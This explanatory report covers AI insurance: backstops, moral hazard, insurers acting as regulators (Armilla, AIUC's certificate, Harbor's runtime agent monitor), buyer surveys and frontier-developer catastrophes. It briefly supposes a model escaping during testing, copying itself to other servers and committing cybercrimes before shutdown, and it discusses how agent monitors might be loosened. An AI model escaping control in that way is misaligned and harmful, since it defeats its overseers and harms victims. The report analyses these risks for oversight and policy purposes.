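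The argument for preparing early is that insurers may withdraw after a disaster, when customers most need them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines until the government stepped in. The main drawback is that companies and insurers may take more risks if they expect taxpayers to pay. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism insurance programme had this effect, whereas Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net profit. Leung and colleagues expect a backstop to be the last of these remedies, because no AI failure has yet caused losses large enough to force a decision. Even the invented insurer's $500 million worst case would fit within the first layer of the nuclear scheme, which private insurers cover.

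## Whether AI insurance makes AI safer

Insurers lose money when a customer's AI system harms someone, so they have a reason to help prevent harm. Some legal scholars argue that this makes them private regulators. An insurer can inspect a system, refuse to cover it, charge less if it has better controls, require changes before renewing a policy, and warn other customers after one has an accident.

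Trout and colleagues give two precedents. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. Much later, the Closed Claims Project pooled medical malpractice claims and drew lessons that helped sharply reduce deaths.

### What Armilla does

Armilla has given public evidence of some of these activities, but not all of them:

| What an insurer can do | What Armilla has made public |
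|---|---|
| Inspect the system | It evaluates systems, and some named customers confirm this |
| Leave part of each loss with the customer | Its example claims include a deductible |
| Charge less for better controls | It tells business partners that well-governed customers will pay less, but gives no discounts |
| Refuse bad risks | No refusals or minimum standards |
| Check the system during the policy | It uses monitoring records, but does not say how often it retests |
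| Require changes | No examples |
| Learn from claims | It keeps a database of lawsuits, but has published no claims of its own |

Armilla may well reject applicants or require them to fix a chatbot before it insures them, since underwriters commonly do both. Without examples of either, nobody outside the company can tell how strict its standards are.

### How insurance can make companies less careful

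Insurance can also encourage carelessness, because the insurer pays for the policyholder's mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a retailer expects five chatbot claims a year of $40,000 each, and could halve the number by paying staff $60,000 to check refund promises. Without insurance, the checks would save it $100,000 in claims. If it had a policy and paid only the first $10,000 of each claim, the checks would save it $25,000, less than the $60,000 they cost.

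The insurer can restore the incentive through the premium. With the same additions for uncertainty and expenses as in the earlier pricing example, the premium would be $300,000 without the checks and $150,000 with them, so the retailer would gain by paying for the checks. But the insurer has to know whether the retailer runs them, and notice if it stops partway through the year.

Armilla's trigger could give companies a reason to delay repairs. Suppose the policy pays only when a chatbot misses its Model Metric, and the target is 95%. A retailer facing a large lawsuit is then better off if its chatbot scored 94% than if it scored 96%. Few companies would sabotage their own chatbot, which would be fraud, but a retailer might be slow to repair one that was already below its target. When the chatbot meets its metric, the retailer still has a reason to prevent errors because it pays for them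 itself.

Insurance may also lead companies to use more AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders admitted to deliberately slowing their use of AI because they feared errors. If insurance persuaded the retailer to double its chatbot's conversations, and the insurer's advice cut the rate of harmful errors by 30%, harmful errors would still rise by 40%.

Competition can weaken an insurer's checks, because a retailer that dislikes one insurer's demands can go to another that asks fewer questions. Some underwriters may not check closely anyway. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different groups different questions, so the comparison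 is rough.

A $25 million policy is large for a specialist like Armilla and should justify a thorough inspection, but it may matter much less to a large customer. A company with $10 billion in revenue is unlikely to redesign a product to save $100,000 on its premium.

Insurers also save nothing by preventing harm that never leads to a claim. A job applicant may not know that a faulty model rejected her, and a shopper who loses $3 to a wrong price will probably not sue. Even when people sue, winning the case may cost less than preventing the harm. The retailer could add a disclaimer to its chatbot instead of fixing the wrong answers.

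### The conditions for regulation by insurance

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to establish when insurers' efforts outweigh moral hazard. His employer, AIUC, would benefit if insurers became regulators, but he says it did not fund the research.

Trout first asks why companies might take too little care before they buy insurance. They may be unable to pay for the harm they could cause, or expect the government to rescue them. They may be racing competitors, underestimating rare disasters, or reluctant to pay for safety research that rivals could copy. If none of these problems exists, insurers have nothing to correct, and insurance can only make companies less careful, through moral hazard.

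He then asks whether insurers have the means and the motive to improve things. The conditions he considers favourable include:

- large business customers, which are worth inspecting individually;
- large potential losses, which insurers cannot afford to learn about by waiting for claims;
- clear and strict liability, which makes preventing harm a better investment than legal manoeuvring;
- stable law and technology, so that insurers can tell which precautions are worth paying for;
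- specialist insurers, especially mutuals, which their policyholders own.

Armilla is a specialist and some of its customers are large, but AI law and technology are changing quickly. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention, and Armilla's $25 million limit is well below that.

The evidence from other industries is mixed. One American study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, while another found strong evidence that car insurance led to moral hazard. Insurance against rare, severe pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm, but insurance against small, frequent pollution had a weak effect or made things worse. Insurers that cover employers against workplace claims have mostly coached them on how to avoid lawsuits, and insurers that cover company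 directors and officers have often failed to take steps that could limit corporate misconduct.

Nuclear power is Trout's most detailed example. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on the results. Yet it was already insuring operators when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The operators then created an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The mutual insures only members of the inspection body and uses that body's findings to set premiums.

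Trout describes the result as unusually effective self-regulation. But federal regulators could also revoke a plant's licence, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurance. Trout calls his review of the empirical research cursory, and his examples are better evidence that insurers can improve safety than of how often they do.

He expects insurers to make less difference for ordinary AI errors, because companies that sell unreliable products already risk losing customers. He names Armilla among the insurers entering this market and says it is too early to know their effect on safety. He thinks insurers can still help business customers, who struggle to judge a complicated AI product, because an insurer that would lose money by being wrong can vouch for the product more credibly than the vendor can.

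### What cyber insurers managed to enforce

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI website, argues without giving data that cyber insurers improved security at countless companies by asking about their safeguards and charging them less if they had good ones.

Academic research has been less encouraging. A 2021 study by Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, which Trout quotes, found that new data and technology were changing how insurers advertised and priced policies, but that the effect on insurers' behaviour was "largely symbolic". This is a serious problem for the idea of insurers as regulators, because an insurer that sets premiums with better software may still do little to change how its customers protect their computers.

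To improve security, a cyber insurer has to know which controls stop attacks and then make customers use them. It is difficult to know which controls work because attackers keep changing their methods and each insurer sees only its own claims, though two industry groups have begun to pool some of the data. Making customers use the controls is hard to do with a questionnaire, because a company can truthfully report that it has bought a security tool when half its staff have never switched it on.

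According to Trout, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that after a breach, insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information hidden, which lowers the company's liability but raises the risk of further harm. If a retailer's lawyers discourage a written account of why its chatbot leaked data, other retailers cannot learn from the leak, and the insurer may not learn much either. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI insurers require a structured technical report before settling major claims.

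A few large cyber insurers sell big policies and invest in modelling and prevention, and Trout thinks the market as a whole is pricing the risk reasonably well. But insurers can profit without reducing the number of breaches, by raising premiums or excluding the worst losses.

An AI insurer can ask a chatbot questions and check its answers, which gives it an advantage over a cyber insurer that relies on a form the customer fills out. That advantage shrinks if the insurer tests the chatbot only once and the policyholder changes the model a month later.

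### AIUC's certificate

AIUC ties its insurance to AIUC-1, a published standard for AI agents. According to *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* (Stan, 2026), the standard has 51 requirements on matters such as how an agent stores passwords, whether it runs in an isolated environment, and when a human oversees it. For each requirement, a company needs a written policy, a technical safeguard and a working procedure. Outside testers also try to break the system every quarter.

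In August 2026, Lovable, which writes software from plain-language instructions, became the first coding-agent platform to earn the certificate. Stan reports that 80% of the people who build with Lovable are non-technical. Most of them probably could not spot a security flaw in the code, so an outside check is valuable. Customers who use a certified agent also get insurance through Lloyd's against the failures the standard addresses.

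Unlike Armilla's private evaluations, a published standard lets a vendor see what it has to fix before it applies. Quarterly tests are also more likely than a single test to catch a change in the model. But vendors could meet the 51 requirements as a formality without making their agents safer, and nobody appears to have published evidence that certified agents cause fewer losses than similar uncertified ones.

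AIUC also has conflicting incentives. It gains customers by granting certificates, but bad certificates would lead to claims. How strongly those claims would deter AIUC from granting bad certificates depends on how the losses are split between AIUC and the Lloyd's underwriters. According to the OECD article, insurers before the 2008 financial crisis guaranteed complex securities that they did not properly understand, and their backing made the securities more attractive to investors. Insurance is a reason to trust a certificate only if the insurer has examined the risk competently.

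### Harbor's attempt to block bad actions

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to intervene while an agent is working. It wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and put its own money behind the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). Harbor launched publicly in October 2026 with $10 million in funding (Insurance Journal, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*, 2026).

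Armilla might test the procurement agent that orders from the wrong suppliers before selling a policy, and AIUC might have outsiders test it every quarter. A system like Harbor's could stop the wrong order from going through. Harbor would also see the mistakes it prevented, which never appear in claims data. If it paid for the mistakes it missed, it would have a strong reason to catch them.

When bad actions are rare, a monitor can block many more good actions than bad ones. Suppose an agent places 10,000 orders, of which 10 are wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of the wrong orders but also stops 1% of the good ones. It would block nine wrong orders and about 100 good ones. The company might accept this if a wrong order could cost $1 million, but if the orders were for cheap valves, the company would probably loosen the monitor's settings or turn it off.

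Some errors are also hard to recognise in time. A payment to an unknown account looks suspicious, but a chatbot's false refund promise may look like a true one unless the monitor can check the retailer's policy. Harbor has just launched and has no public record with either kind of error. Two $5 million claims would use up all its funding.

### Customers who ask for proof

Insurance can influence safety only if companies buy it, and the most overconfident companies may be the least likely to. Customers can push them to buy it by refusing to sign contracts with uninsured vendors. According to Trout, AI developers already practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell to large companies.

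Armilla says the same is now happening with AI insurance, and that Fortune 1000 companies are making it "a standard condition" of purchases. It does not name the companies or say how many there are, and it is using the claim to sell policies. The claim is plausible, because Lovable also sought its certificate to satisfy corporate purchasing departments.

Even if customers commonly required AI vendors to carry insurance, the requirement might do little for safety. A vendor that needs proof of insurance quickly has reason to choose the cheapest policy that satisfies the contract, which may come from the insurer that asks the fewest questions. The customer would do better to ask how the insurer tested the product and what the policy excludes.

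Armilla's other evidence of demand is the survey behind the Geneva Association's *Nine in ten businesses show interest in insurance cover* (2025). The association polled 600 people online in February 2025, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. Respondents had to use generative AI at work, have bought or renewed business insurance in the past three years, and have a say in their organisation's insurance decisions, so the results do not represent businesses in general.

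More than 90% of respondents to a Geneva Association survey expressed interest in insurance for generative AI risks. Armilla describes this as a need for "dedicated coverage", which goes further than the survey's findings. Asked which types of insurance should cover these risks, respondents most often chose cyber insurance, while just over 40% chose standalone AI insurance.

More than two-thirds of respondents also said they would pay extra for Gen-AI-related coverage, by at least 10% of their current insurance costs. The association calls this "surprisingly high" and advises caution. Respondents were not choosing a real policy with a price, a limit and exclusions, and their answers did not commit them to buying one.

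For a company that spends $100,000 a year on insurance, an extra 10% would be $10,000. Under the 2024 terms for Armilla's warranty, that would barely cover the cheapest assessment, leaving almost nothing for the premium. The smallest firms were also less willing to pay more, with fewer than 40% accepting a 10% increase.

More than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed they already had insurance for generative AI risks, so many may see no need to buy more. Companies that had suffered severe AI failures were also more interested in coverage, which raises the problem of adverse selection.

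The survey is good evidence that companies worry about AI losses, but it does not show how many had bought a policy. Deloitte's estimate of US$80 million in AI insurance premiums for 2025 suggests that few had.

### Catastrophes at AI developers

A retailer's false refund promises are a very different problem from a disaster caused by a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most advanced models. Trout gives the example of a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

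Armilla's $25 million would do little for the victims of such an accident. Split among a million people, it would come to $25 each. It would also do little to deter the developer. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, and the policy is at most 0.5% of that. For the same reason, a policy this small is unlikely to make a developer much more careless.

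Armilla's evaluations also test for different problems. Checking whether a retailer's chatbot answers correctly would not show whether the model behind it could help someone attack a power grid. Trout expects existing business policies to exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

Trout thinks insurance could do more good here than it does for ordinary errors, if the policies were much larger. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, 800 times Armilla's limit. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion bill, though several start-ups might not. His figures for the start-ups date from 2025, and their finances change quickly. He had expected the main problem to be developers that could not pay for the damage they caused.

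Trout now considers other problems more important. Developers are racing for customers, so they put off research on rare dangers when it would not improve their products. Rivals can copy much of the safety research a developer pays for. One company's accident could turn the public against the whole industry, but that company would bear only part of the harm. Young companies with optimistic founders may also underestimate disasters they have never experienced. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

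His solution is to require leading developers to buy insurance against catastrophes. He would prefer a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, and would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. With a single insurer, developers could not switch to a more lenient one, and the insurer would keep more of the benefit of any safety research it funded. Such a mutual would resemble the developers' pool that Trout and colleagues propose.

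The proposal has weaknesses. Trout judges the strength of each problem without measuring it. He also accepts that insurers are bad at pricing dangers nobody has thought of. Insurers did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long business closures of the pandemic. Developers that owned their insurer might also vote for weak rules if they all wanted to move quickly, so governments would still need to supervise them. Insurance also cannot compensate anyone for human extinction, which some AI researchers consider possible.

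AI developers are unlikely to form a mutual insurer on their own. American nuclear operators did not form theirs until after the Three Mile Island accident, even though the danger they faced was more familiar.
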